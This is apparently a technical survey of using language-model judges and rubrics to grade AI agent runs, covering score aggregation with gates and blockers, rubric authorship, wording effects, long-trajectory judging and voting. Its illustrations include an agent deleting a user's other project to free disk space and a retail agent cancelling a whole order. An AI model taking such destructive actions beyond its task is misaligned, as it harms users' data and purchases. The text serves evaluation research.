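### Turning the verdicts into one result

The strictest rule passes a run only if every item passes. Suppose a rubric has ten items and the judge is right on each 95% of the time, with independent errors. A perfect run then passes about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). A run that should fail one item passes only if the judge gets that item wrong and the other nine right, which happens about 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁹). To pass 90% of perfect runs, the judge would need to be right on about 99% of items.

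A weighted sum with a pass mark is more forgiving. With ten equal weights and a pass mark of 90%, a run can lose one item and still pass. A third option keeps the weighted sum but makes a critical item a gate, which means that the run fails if that item fails, whatever its total. Under the same assumptions, the three rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Perfect run passes | Run failing one minor item passes | Run failing only the critical item passes |
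|---|---|---|---|
| All ten items must pass | 60% | 3% | 3% |
| Weighted sum of at least 90% | 91% | 65% | 65% |
| Weighted sum of at least 90%, with the critical item as a gate | 88% | 64% | 5% |

The gate rejects most runs with a critical failure and passes most perfect ones. It also passes about two thirds of the runs with one minor failure, which is acceptable only if the user would tolerate that failure.

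Real judges do not make errors this evenly. A judge that recognises 99% of satisfied items and 80% of unsatisfied ones is also 95% accurate if 79% of the items are satisfied. Under the strict rule, it would pass 90% of perfect runs, but also 18% of runs with one failed item. Errors can also cluster in the same runs. In *Odysseys*, the all-must-pass verdict (kappa 0.85) agreed with humans slightly better than the verdicts on individual items did. One likely reason is that many failed runs failed several items, so a single wrong verdict didn't change the outcome.

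Another weakness of the strict rule is that a trivial item can reject a run as easily as an essential one. *Autorubric* (2026) compared different judges' verdicts on reports from three research agents and found the least agreement on the least important criteria, with a kappa of 0.48 compared with 0.57 and 0.53 for the more important ones. A weighted sum limits the effect of such items. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) adds that equal weights give an uncertain verdict as much influence as a confident one. Lowering the weight of uncertain verdicts is reasonable for minor items, but it would be dangerous for a critical item, where an uncertain verdict should be checked again.

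Weighted sums also show progress that a strict rule hides. In the ExpertCrowd-SWE tests, four of the weaker models earned full credit on only 1.0% to 3.8% of their runs but averaged partial scores of 32.2% to 40.0%. But partial credit can overstate success. On PaperBench, an agent built on o1 scored 24.4% overall, nearly all of it for writing plausible code, and 0.0% on the leaves for reproducing the paper's results.

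The most serious problem is that easy items can hide a harmful action. Suppose a rubric for task 51 has 20 equally weighted items, one of which asks whether the agent left the user's other files alone. An agent that deletes another project to free disk space but passes every other item scores 95%. A harmless agent that misses two minor items scores 90%, so the destructive run ranks higher. Adding another 20 easy items would raise the destructive run's score to 97.5%.

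Giving the harmful action more weight helps only to a limited extent. With a pass mark of 80%, an item must carry more than 20% of the weight to fail a run on its own, so at most four items can do this. The extra weight also raises the score of an agent that does nothing, because it leaves the user's files alone.

Vrdoljak and colleagues avoid both problems with gates that carry no weight. They also use blockers, which are essential items that limit the score without reducing it to zero. If cᵢ is the score on item i and wᵢ is its weight, the result is:

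- 0, if any gate fails;
- the smaller of Σ wᵢcᵢ and a fixed cap, such as 0.60, if all gates pass but a blocker fails;
- Σ wᵢcᵢ, otherwise.

On task 51, deleting the user's files would be a gate, so the destructive run would score 0. Failing to hide the text could be a blocker, so a run that did everything except hide the text would score at most 60%.

A program should apply these rules after the judge has returned its verdicts. If the rules are only in the prompt, the model has to apply each one while also reading the evidence. *Graph-Structured Rubrics* (2026) tested a system in which the model judges the individual criteria and a fixed program applies the gates and totals. On all four of its datasets for scoring single responses, this system matched the reference scores more often than either direct scoring or a plain weighted sum.

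A false fail does more harm on a gate because it sets the whole score to zero. If the judge wrongly fails 5% of the runs that meet a gate's condition, 5% of perfect runs score zero with one gate, and 23% do with five such gates. Vrdoljak and colleagues use gates in only 14 of their 100 tasks, and ordinary code can check conditions such as whether the repository's own tests are unchanged. When a gate needs a model's judgement, it makes sense to have a second judge or a person confirm the failure before the score drops to zero.

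## Deciding who writes the rubric

A judge can apply a rubric without a single mistake and still return the wrong verdict, because the rubric itself may be wrong. A draft can fail in four ways:

| Error | Example on task 51 |
|---|---|
| Omitted requirement | No item covers the manual check for the hidden text |
| Invented requirement | The script must have a command-line interface |
| Uneven detail | Six items cover the script's layout and one covers the hidden text |
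| Item nobody can verify | The agent understood the blog post |

A developer can get rubric items from domain experts, from a model that reads only the task, from existing test code, or from a model that reads both the task and agents' runs. These sources differ in price and in the errors they tend to introduce.

### Domain experts

The main drawback of using experts is the time it takes. For *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents that edit PowerPoint files, the rubrics took about 150 hours of human work, even though models wrote the first drafts. For *Agent-ValueBench*, psychologists reviewed 4,335 model-written rubrics and repaired or rewrote 373 of them, about 9%.

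Experts are good at anticipating problems that the task description doesn't mention. *AdaRubric* (2026), a method that generates rubrics for agent tasks, sometimes missed unusual cases that experts had included, such as CAPTCHAs or rate limits on websites. But experts also add requirements that aren't in the task. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that the expert rubrics in one financial benchmark list many facts that the query doesn't request. An expert may think any good analyst would include them, but an agent that answers only the question loses marks.

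A rubric that works for people may also need rewording for a model. In *Trace2Eval* (2026), which evaluates coding agents, annotators refined a rubric until they agreed with each other, and the researchers then gave it to a model judge. The judge's scores didn't match the human ones well enough, so the researchers reworded its scoring instructions over several rounds. On several dimensions, the judge eventually agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. Repeated rewording can fit the instructions to the particular runs used, so it helps to keep some labelled runs aside for a final check.

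### A model that reads only the task

A model can draft a rubric from the task in one call, so this is the cheapest source. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, compared such rubrics with human ones on 1,147 pairs of written responses. Each judge had to pick the response that people preferred, first without a rubric, then with a rubric it had generated, and then with a human-written one. Four of their seven judges scored as follows:

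| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% |

Across all seven, the human rubric outperformed the generated one by 22 to 28 percentage points. The gap may be smaller on ordinary cases, because the researchers favoured difficult pairs, including many in which the worse response was longer or better formatted. The test also used written responses, so it is indirect evidence about agent trajectories.

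The five rubric-generation methods that Zhang and colleagues examined recovered 26% to 54% of the items in the human rubrics, and 54% to 76% of the generated items matched no human item. Some of the unmatched items may be reasonable requirements that the annotators left out, but others clearly aren't. For example, one user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to MongoDB "to handle all the cases", which is impossible. The human rubric required the response to admit this. The generated rubric required particular software libraries, and the judge using it rejected the response that admitted it.

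More computation didn't help. When GPT-4o-mini sampled 32 rubrics instead of four, its accuracy fell slightly, from 48.0% to 46.8%. But Gemini-3-Flash reached 75.4% accuracy with two human-written rubric items, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

Generated rubrics can look better than they are. Five experts rated *AdaRubric*'s rubrics between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 on relevance, overlap and completeness, compared with 4.4 to 4.6 for expert-designed ones. These ratings may undercount missing items, which are harder for a reader to spot than bad ones. Items can also be too vague to check. *FinAutoRubric* found that other generators named most of the experts' criteria but left out the correct values. If an item only requires a report to state the operating margin, a wrong figure will pass.

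### Existing test code and the grounded checklist

Where a task already has tests, a model can turn them into readable items at little cost. But the items then inherit the tests' gaps and any requirements that the user never stated. *Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* describes a method, GCPC, that guards against unstated requirements by tying every item to the instruction as well. People write general rules for good items once, and the method then works as follows:

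1. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reads the task instruction and the test code. It doesn't see any trajectory, outcome or reference solution. It writes 4 to 15 items per task and attaches a word-for-word quotation from the instruction to each.
2. The model also records how to verify each item. Of the 713 items for 87 tasks, an existing test covers 82.3%, a program could check another 14.9% if someone wrote the code, and 2.8% need judgement.
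3. A program confirms that each quotation appears in the instruction, that each cited test exists, and that the item states a requirement instead of copying test code. The researchers review and regenerate any checklist that fails.
4. The researchers freeze the checklist before looking at any trajectory.
5. A judge from a different model family, GPT-5.4-mini, reads the execution log and answers yes, no or abstain for each item. Tool outputs and file contents count as evidence, but the agent's claims do not.
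6. A script divides the number of yes answers by the number of yes and no answers.

A variant adds the official test result as one more item after the judge has finished. A run that gets yes on all nine items but fails the tests then scores 9/10 instead of 9/9.

The quotation makes it harder to invent a requirement, but it also excludes any requirement the user didn't state. If the user never tells the agent in task 51 to leave their other projects alone, the model has nothing to quote for that item, so a developer has to write standing rules like this one separately.

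GCPC's advantage in predicting whether a run passed its tests is uncertain. In an evaluation that drew on 4,455 runs, it reached an AUROC of 0.689, compared with 0.619 when the same judge model gave one overall rating. But in the paired comparison, the gain was 0.056, with a 95% interval that includes zero (−0.002 to 0.118). The comparison also favored the checklist, because the model that wrote it had read the tests that decide the outcome. GCPC's closer agreement with human preferences, covered in the previous section, is more independent evidence, but it comes from only 96 runs.

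Another experiment tested whether the judge relied on the evidence. For 218 cases in which it had answered yes, the researchers replaced the decisive evidence with a plausible but wrong value. The judge changed its answer to no or abstain in 78% of them and still answered yes in the rest. The scores also depend on which model is the judge. Three passes with the same model agreed closely, but scores from Claude Haiku 4.5 had a correlation of only 0.615 with the original ones.

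The script leaves abstentions out of the score, so a run with one yes and seven abstentions scores 100%. The researchers therefore report the score with the share of items the judge could decide. On SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix, the judge abstained on 42.1% of items. In 58 of 74 pairs of one successful and one failed run, it gave both runs the same score. In one pair, both runs satisfied every item drawn from the bug report, and only the official tests revealed a difference.

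### A model that has seen trajectories

Reading agents' work can reveal failures that nobody thought to list. In *Efficient Test-Time Adaptation through Human-Agent Interaction* (2026), rubrics that a model wrote from the task alone gave agents' unassisted work average scores of 98.3% on writing and 88.7% on data visualisation, but human-written rubrics caught failures that these missed. Rubrics built from people's interactions with the agents did as well as the human-written ones on writing and caught 17.9% more failures on visualisation. In *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents, the rubric writer is instructed to base each item on something present in, or noticeably absent from, the agent's trajectory.

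The developer has to collect runs first and may have to label them. In *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation*, Quinn, Dylan and colleagues (2026) used labelled runs to revise a rubric automatically, then froze it for new runs. On customer-service tasks, its false-pass rate was 11.5%, compared with 17.3% for a generic rubric. False passes are the right error to reduce, but the difference comes from three trajectories, so it could easily be due to chance.

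*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026) avoids human labels by comparing responses from a stronger and a weaker model, and removes an item if the weaker model's pass rate is more than ten percentage points higher. The researchers, who work at Handshake AI, report that the scores agreed with expert rubrics 9% better than those of the best alternative generator. They tested the method on written responses. With agents, the filter could remove an item that catches unauthorised shortcuts if stronger agents take those shortcuts more often than weaker ones.

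A more basic objection is that a rubric written after reading the run can be written to fit whatever the agent did. Suppose a model reads the run of task 51 that produced 768-pixel images and then writes "Are all the images the same size?" The run passes, although the user wanted 1080p. Two agents are also hard to compare if each has its own rubric. For *RubricBench*, annotators wrote their rubric items without seeing any responses, to avoid this kind of bias. *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026), on computer-use agents, also derives its task criteria from the request before scoring a run, and separately assesses how the agent worked.

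It is unclear how often adapted rubrics excuse failures in practice. A reasonable compromise is to use trajectories as a source of new rubric items, but never as a reason to remove or weaken a requirement from the request. Each new item should be worded to apply to any run of the task, as *DRACO* also requires, and the judge should apply it to every run in the comparison.

### Testing the rubric and testing its use

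The 91.8% agreement in *Agent-ValueBench* comes from a test in which three psychologists scored 100 trajectories without seeing the judge's scores or which model had produced each run. They were instructed to apply the rubric exactly as written. The test therefore measures how well the judge applied the rubric's items, including its tendency to give too much credit for partly satisfied items, but not whether they were the right items. If a rubric for task 51 left out the hidden text, the judge and the psychologists could agree on every item and all pass a run that hid nothing.

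In a separate check of the content, psychologists rated 60 of the rubrics for qualities such as coverage and clarity, giving an average score of 3.85 out of 4. These ratings came after an earlier round of review and repair, and they don't measure whether the rubrics lead to correct verdicts.

*PPT-Eval* tested its rubrics more directly. For 30 tasks, annotators made two to four solutions completed to different degrees, and the researchers compared each rubric score with the expected range. The researchers found more problems to fix, even after two rounds of expert review.

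### How much the wording matters

Two rubric items can mean the same thing and still get different verdicts. Han and Kim (2026), in *Same Rule, Different Verdicts*, wrote 12 criteria for support conversations in several equivalent forms and gave them to six low-cost models. With English rubrics, rewriting an affirmative item as its negated equivalent changed a model's verdict in 12.1% of cases, and rewriting a condition as an equivalent exception changed it in 11.0%. With Korean rubrics, the figures were 14.1% and 14.9%. At least one verdict in each of these cases must be wrong, but the study has no human labels to show which.

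One Korean item required that the counsellor "does not finish the final turn without summarizing". A judge correctly noted that the counsellor had summarised, then marked the rule as violated. Judges also disagreed with each other much more on items with negations, conditions or exceptions than on affirmative ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, changed its verdict in at most 3.5% of the constructed cases, but it also ran with reasoning on, so it's hard to say whether the model or the reasoning made the difference.

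A judge may also ignore a change to the criteria that should affect its verdict. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reversed the meaning of criteria for 1,000 health conversations, which should have reversed every verdict. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases for responses from Gemma and 32.2% for responses from LLaMA. A small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been exact opposites, but that is unlikely to explain such a large shortfall.

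Numbered scales add another source of error. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) reversed the numbers attached to each level while keeping the definitions the same, and judges' scores shifted with the numbering. Yes-or-no items avoid this problem. The surrounding prompt can also affect verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in 5 of 20 cases, a very small sample.

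*From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) found that scores stayed relatively stable under paraphrasing when the system converted the rubric into a fixed scoring specification and then adjusted the scores statistically. Whatever method a developer uses, the rubric's exact wording is part of the judge, so the developer should measure the error rates again if the wording changes.

### Reviewing a draft rubric

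Suppose a model that has read only the request for task 51 drafts these five items:

1. Does `src/visualize.py` follow the method in the blog post?
2. Does the script have a command-line interface?
3. Are there 1080p control images in `results/`?
4. Are there no images that lack the text "FUTURE"?
5. Did the agent understand the technique?

A reviewer can work through the draft in this order:

1. Match each item to words in the request. Item 2 has no match, so the reviewer deletes it. An unstated requirement can stay if there is a good reason for it, such as leaving the user's other files alone, but the reviewer should record that reason.
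2. Go through the request and look for an item that covers each part. This reveals that the draft omits the manual check, so the reviewer adds an item for it.
3. Write down the evidence that would settle each item. No file or log entry can show that the agent understood the technique, so item 5 goes. A judge that can't open the images should abstain on the resolution.
4. Settle ambiguities and simplify the wording. Item 3 combines the resolution with the location, so it becomes two items. Item 4 becomes "Do the images hide the text 'FUTURE'?" The user, or whoever owns the task, should decide what "control image" means.
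5. Try the rubric on a few runs that a person has already judged without it. These should include a correct run, an empty workspace and a plain picture of the word FUTURE. If the user wants hidden text and the plain picture passes, the rubric is wrong even if every judge agrees on the verdict.
6. Freeze the items, their wording and the rule for adding them up. If a later run exposes a missing requirement, add it as a new version and grade the earlier runs again.

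## Checking rubric items against a long trajectory

Once the rubric is frozen, the judge has to answer each item from the record of the run. A coding agent's log can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the evidence for an item may be a single line or spread over every tool call. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges get this step right. In each of the 2,458 cases in its benchmark, RuVerBench, the judge receives a fixed output and one rubric item and decides whether the output satisfies the item.

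### What RuVerBench contains

Deep research accounts for 1,615 of the cases. In these cases, an agent searches for sources and writes a report, and the judge sees only the question and the report, which averages 7,100 tokens. The other 843 cases come from coding agents working in software repositories. For these, the judge sees the whole trajectory, including tool calls, failed attempts and repairs. The trajectories average 49,400 tokens and have up to 180 turns.

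A hired team and an internal group labelled every case independently. They agreed on 90.4% of the cases, with a kappa of 0.808, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The labelling took about 500 hours. In the resulting labels, 39% of the research items and 83% of the coding items were satisfied. Because of this imbalance, the researchers score judges by balanced accuracy, which they calculate separately for four categories of item and then average.

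The rubric items in RuVerBench are probably easier to judge than those in most rubrics in use. The researchers removed about 6% of the source rubrics as ambiguous or unverifiable, such as one that required the "most up-to-date" information without giving a date. They also excluded items that called for subjective preference or combined several independent conditions. A developer's own rubric is likely to contain some items of these kinds, and a judge will do worse on them.

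### How well the judges did

The researchers tested 18 models, using versions available in April and May 2026, so newer models may score higher. Some of the balanced accuracies were:

| Judge | Research | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 94.7 | 86.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 92.2 | 84.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7 | 85.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.4 | 89.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 89.8 | 74.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 88.1 | 71.6 |
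| Human reference | 94.5 | 90.5 |

The best judges score close to the human reference, but that reference is an average of two quite different scores. On coding, the hired team scored 94.8 against the final labels and the internal group scored 86.2, with GPT-5.4 between them. The comparison also favours the humans, because their verdicts became the final label wherever the two groups agreed.

How well a judge grades research reports is a poor guide to how well it grades coding trajectories. Qwen3.5-9B trailed the best judge by 6.6 points on research and by 17.8 on coding, while GPT-5.4 ranked fifth on research and first on coding. Overall scores can also hide a weakness in one category. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 87.8 on coding items about planning but 72.1 on those about tool use.

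Length is one likely reason coding is harder, though the questions in the two sets also differ. *Aligning Agents via Planning* found that accuracy was fairly stable on trajectories under 4,000 tokens but dropped sharply above 32,000, where several judges did worse than chance. The drop was steepest for judges that compared two trajectories in one prompt, which doubles the text. Some strong models remain accurate on long inputs, however. When Subramanian had judges choose between two responses to a long text, GPT-5.6 stayed at about 81% from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. A small decision model started at 78% and fell about 20 points by 8,000 tokens.

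*Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) found that the effect of length on judge accuracy depended on the dataset. In one set of written outputs, some judges were more accurate on the longer ones. A developer can check how length affects a judge by splitting the labelled runs by length and scoring the judge on each group.

### Accepting fragments and adding requirements

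Peng and colleagues read through the mistakes of the strongest models and found two main kinds.

One mistake is to treat partial evidence as proof that an item is fully satisfied. A coding item required the agent to parameterise similar tests, which means writing one test that runs on several inputs instead of copying it for each. GPT-5.4 passed the item because some tests were parameterised, although others in the same trajectory were still near-copies. On task 51, a judge would make this mistake if it found one 1080p image in the log and overlooked two smaller ones.

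The opposite mistake is to add a requirement that the item doesn't contain. In one research case, a report described GitHub's filters for suggestions that match public code, and the human label was "satisfied". Claude Opus 4.7 marked the item as failed because the report never explicitly called the filter a necessary mitigation.

A judge can also replace the item with its own rule. One item required the agent to write to the user in Chinese. The agent wrote in English, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed it because the user's prompt was in English. Matching the user's language is usually sensible, but here it violated the item.

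How strict a model is depends on the kind of work. On coding, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 became more lenient and Claude Opus 4.7 was the strict one. A correction for a model's strictness on one kind of task therefore may not hold for another.

Some of these mistakes may come from the instructions. The annotators had nine written decision rules, including one that a plan to do something does not show that the agent did it, so they had to check both the tool call and its result. The judge's coding prompt had no such rule and listed only the agent's messages, reasoning and tool calls as things to inspect, not the tool outputs. On task 51, an agent might write "I will now check the images" and then never open them. Under the annotators' rule, that message does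 not show that the agent checked the images, but the judge's prompt does not cover this case. The researchers did not test a prompt containing the annotators' rules, though it would be easy to try.

### Strict and flexible prompts

They did test two simpler changes to the prompt. The strict version told the judge to pass an item only if the output satisfied it explicitly and completely, and to fail anything implicit, ambiguous or partial. The flexible version told it to accept different wording with the same meaning. This test used six models and a fixed 20% of the benchmark. On coding, balanced accuracy changed by the following number of points:

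| Judge | Strict prompt | Flexible prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +11.8 | −5.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +8.5 | −5.6 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +2.8 | +1.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −1.0 | −8.1 |
| GLM-5.1 | −4.6 | −4.1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | −9.2 | −2.5 |

On coding, the two weakest models gained the most from a strict prompt, which fits Peng and colleagues' conclusion that weaker models are more sensitive to the prompt. But Kimi K2.6, the strongest of the six, had the second-largest change, which was a loss. A simpler reading is that a strict prompt helps a judge that is too lenient and harms one that is already strict enough. On research reports the changes were smaller, between −4.0 and +2.4 points.

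The exact sizes of these changes are uncertain. A fifth of the coding set is about 169 items, and if the sample has the same mix as the whole set, only about 29 of them are unsatisfied. Those 29 account for half of balanced accuracy, so one changed verdict among them would move a pooled score by about 1.7 points, and averaging over categories can make the shift larger. Seed 2.0 Pro improved with both prompts, which suggests that the smaller changes may mean little.

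Whether a judge gives its verdict before or after its explanation can also affect its grades. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders, using a 3-billion-parameter model and a 20-billion-parameter model to grade answers to medical and scientific questions. Giving the verdict first was the most accurate choice in five of eight settings, but it also made the judges more lenient, so they recognised more of the satisfied items and caught fewer of the unsatisfied ones. The reference labels came from a vote of three larger models, not from people. For a developer worried about false passes, these results are a weak reason to ask for the explanation first.

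### Several items in one call

A rubric with ten items needs ten calls if the judge answers one at a time, and each call contains the same long log. The obvious saving is to put several items in one prompt. Peng and colleagues compared this with single-item calls. On research reports it did little harm: with four items per call, the six models' scores changed by between −1.9 and +0.8 points. On coding trajectories, every model lost accuracy with four or five items per call, often by more than ten points. Four of the models changed as follows:

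| Items per call | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.1 | Seed 2.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20.0 | −8.9 | −4.9 | −1.9 |
| 3 | −25.6 | −27.8 | −19.3 | −11.5 |
| 4 | −31.3 | −26.0 | −23.0 | −15.7 |
| 5 | −19.7 | −31.6 | −35.4 | −25.8 |

Some of these losses look too large to take literally. GLM-5.1 scored 80.8 on the full coding set. If it started near that level here, a loss of 35 points would leave it below the 50 that random answers would earn. The small number of unsatisfied items probably exaggerates the changes in score. Formatting errors may also contribute, since the researchers replaced any answer they couldn't parse with a random one, and a model has more chances to get the format wrong when it must give five verdicts. Still, every model scored lower with four and five items per prompt, so batching on long trajectories seems a bad idea.

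The researchers attribute this to the judge having to make several decisions over the same long context, with the evidence for each scattered through it. Results on shorter texts are compatible with this explanation. In the medical and scientific test, Zhang and colleagues found that batching lowered accuracy in seven of eight settings, but the larger judge changed much less than the smaller one. The smaller judge passed more items when it saw them together, especially those early and in the middle of the list. A developer who has to batch can shuffle the items and check whether the verdicts change.

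*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) also tested three inexpensive language models both one criterion at a time and with the whole rubric at once, using 5,003 pairs of a criterion and a text (an essay, chat reply or short answer). Reading the whole rubric at once did not change the study's main conclusions about how these judges compare with decision models. This result gives no sign of losses like those on coding trajectories, though it does not directly measure the effect of batching criteria.

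Batching rubric items therefore seems reasonable when the report is short and the judge is strong. For a 50,000-token trajectory, checking one item per call is safer, and a developer who wants to batch should first measure how much accuracy this loses on labelled runs.

### Why repeated votes stop helping

Repeated voting helped a little. On coding, using three votes instead of one raised the six models' scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points. Most of the gain came within three to five votes. On research reports, even nine votes added less than a point.

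The reason lies in how a majority works. Let p be the chance that one call gives the correct answer on a particular item. If the calls are independent and k is odd, the chance that a majority of k votes is correct is

P(k) = Σ C(k, j) × pʲ × (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over j from (k + 1)/2 to k

where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j votes out of k. For three values of p, this gives:

| One vote correct | Three votes | Five votes | Nine votes |
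|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 99% | over 99% |
| 70% | 78% | 84% | 90% |
| 30% | 22% | 16% | 10% |

Voting over repeated calls favours the answer the judge gives most often for each item. This removes occasional slips when the judge is usually right about an item, but makes the wrong answer more likely when it usually misreads the item. For example, a judge that accepts "some tests are parameterised" as enough will tend to do so on every call, so more calls are unlikely to correct the error.

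This can lower a judge's total score. On coding, GPT-OSS-120B gained 0.6 points with three votes, but with nine votes it scored 3.6 points lower than with one. Peng and colleagues split its items by how often it was right over nine runs. It was usually wrong on 19.8% of them, and on those a single call was correct only 10.5% of the time. Nine-vote accuracy on these items was 0% by definition, because the judge got each one wrong in most of the nine runs. The 10.5% shows that most of these errors were stable and not near-ties.

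In this test, the researchers compared the majority vote with a single vote, both at a temperature of 1. Temperature controls how random a model's answers are, so a single call at a lower temperature might achieve some of the gain from voting, as it did in Mohammadi's test.

Repeating a judgment also does not correct an error that the judge makes every time. The votes are then unanimous, so their agreement is not evidence that the verdict is right. Rewording the item, splitting it, or using a different model may remove the error.

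### Fitting the log into the judge's context

All of this assumes that the judge can read the whole log. One approach is to send the whole log once for each rubric item. *MyPCBench* does this for 184 tasks on a simulated desktop, with 1,191 rubric items in total. For each item, the judge (Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) receives the task, the item, the agent's full list of actions and every screenshot in order (up to 100 per run). Grading all six agents in the benchmark takes more than 7,000 judge calls.

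The prompt has several rules to guard against known errors. The judge must consider only the item it is given and base its answer on what the screenshots and actions show. If the item requires a filter or a sort, the result must be visible. If the agent met the requirement and later undid it, the item fails. This last rule addresses the error in *iOSWorld*'s example of the deleted alarm.

*MyPCBench* does not report its own comparison with human labels and relies on the one in *Odysseys*, which used the same method and judge model. On 120 web trajectories, the judge's verdicts on rubric items had a precision of 93.9%, a recall of 96.0% and an accuracy of 92.3%. These figures imply that about three quarters of the items were satisfied and that the judge wrongly passed nearly a fifth of the unsatisfied ones, a weakness that the overall accuracy obscures.

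All 120 trajectories also came from one agent, Claude Opus 4.6, working mainly in a browser. In *MyPCBench*, agents can also use a command line, and about half of GPT-5.5's actions were shell commands. The judge receives only the screenshots and one line per action, which may leave out what a command returned. The accuracy measured on *Odysseys* may therefore not hold for runs that use the command line.

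The other approach is to shorten the log. Cutting it at a fixed length is risky. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) found on three benchmarks that judges were less accurate when the prompt had to be truncated to fit, often by a lot for models with short context windows. Phan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents*, describe a more selective method called LiteTrajEval, built at Huawei. It works as follows:

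1. Before any grading, a language model reads step outputs from past runs and writes rules for recognising suspicious ones. The rules mark a step as a warning or an error, and every other step counts as normal.
2. For a new run, a program applies the rules, rewrites bulky tool results in a more compact form, and replaces repeated text with a short reference to its earlier appearance.
3. If the log is still over 50,000 characters, the program shortens the outputs of normal steps first, then warnings, then errors. Each step keeps a guaranteed minimum, which is largest for errors. The order of the steps stays intact.
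4. Within a shortened step, the program keeps the passages most relevant to the task and to that step's input, and avoids passages that repeat each other.
5. One judge call reads the result and returns rubric scores, the steps where it thinks the run went wrong, and an explanation.

Phan and colleagues compared this with AgentRx, a method that uses several calls per run, on 73 failed runs. Both methods used GPT-5-mini as the judge. The table shows how often each method reported any failure and, in the runs where it did, how many of the human-marked failures it located to within three steps.

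| | AgentRx | LiteTrajEval |
|---|---|---|
| Magentic-One runs, failure reported | 43 of 44 | 43 of 44 |
| Magentic-One runs, failures located | 35 of 77 | 64 of 77 |
| Retail runs, failure reported | 25 of 29 | 26 of 29 |
| Retail runs, failures located | 16 of 27 | 23 of 28 |

LiteTrajEval also cost about a sixth as much and finished more than eight times faster. These are good results for finding where a failed run went wrong, but they are weak evidence of how accurately the judge answers rubric items. Every run in the test had failed, so a judge that reported a failure every time would have had a perfect detection rate. The location score also doesn't penalize naming extra steps. In the one example the paper prints in full, LiteTrajEval names three steps and AgentRx names one.

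The test also doesn't isolate the effect of shortening, because the researchers never gave the same judge the full logs. The retail logs average about 36,000 characters, so most of them probably fit within the limit without shortening. The Magentic-One logs are a better test of shortening because they average about 83,000 characters.

Deciding what to keep by looking for errors can miss mistakes that produce no error message. The rules alone found something suspicious in only 25 of the 44 Magentic-One runs and 9 of the 29 retail runs. In one retail run, a customer wanted to cancel only a garden hose, but the agent cancelled the entire order. The cancellation went through normally, so there was no error message. LiteTrajEval's judge did find the mistake, but in a longer log a step like this would be among the first to be shortened. On task 51, the line reporting that the script saved a 768-pixel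 image is also an ordinary success message.

A developer who grades one item at a time can instead choose the passages relevant to that item. For the image-size item, the program would keep any line that mentions pixels or dimensions, whatever its status. Subramanian similarly suggests retrieving the relevant passages before giving a long input to a small decision model.

Grading from a shortened log works best for items that a single piece of evidence can settle, such as whether the agent opened the images. It is much less safe for items about everything the agent did. For example, when a judge checks whether the agent left the user's other files alone, the program that shortened the log may have dropped the one command that deleted something. Checking such items requires the whole log or a program that goes through every tool call. One RuVerBench item required the agent to read a file before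 editing it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly passed a run in which the agent had created a file and then edited it without reading it. A short script could have caught this by comparing the read and edit calls.

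## Combining votes from several judge models

A panel of different models can remove some errors that repeated voting by one model leaves in place. How many it removes depends largely on how often the judges are wrong about the same cases.

### From Condorcet's jury to panels of models

The argument for panels goes back to a jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose several people vote on a question with two possible answers, each is right with the same probability above one half, and their errors are independent. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single member, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If each member is right 70% of the time, the majority vote of 101 members is right over 99.99% of the time. The arithmetic is the same for repeated votes from one model.

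Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, applied the idea to language models at a time when most evaluations relied on GPT-4 as the only judge. Their panel had three smaller models from different companies: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. Each one compared answers to factual questions with a reference answer, and the panel took what the paper calls the "max" vote, apparently the majority. The kappas with human verdicts were:

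| Judge | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.627 | 0.841 | 0.830 |
| Best panel member | 0.749 | 0.902 | 0.873 |
| Panel | 0.763 | 0.906 | 0.867 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on all three datasets and cost seven to eight times less. But it only narrowly beat its best member on two of them, and did worse on the third. GPT-4 was also an unusually weak baseline here. Its kappa on Natural Questions rose from 0.627 to 0.725 when the researchers told it not to "overthink".

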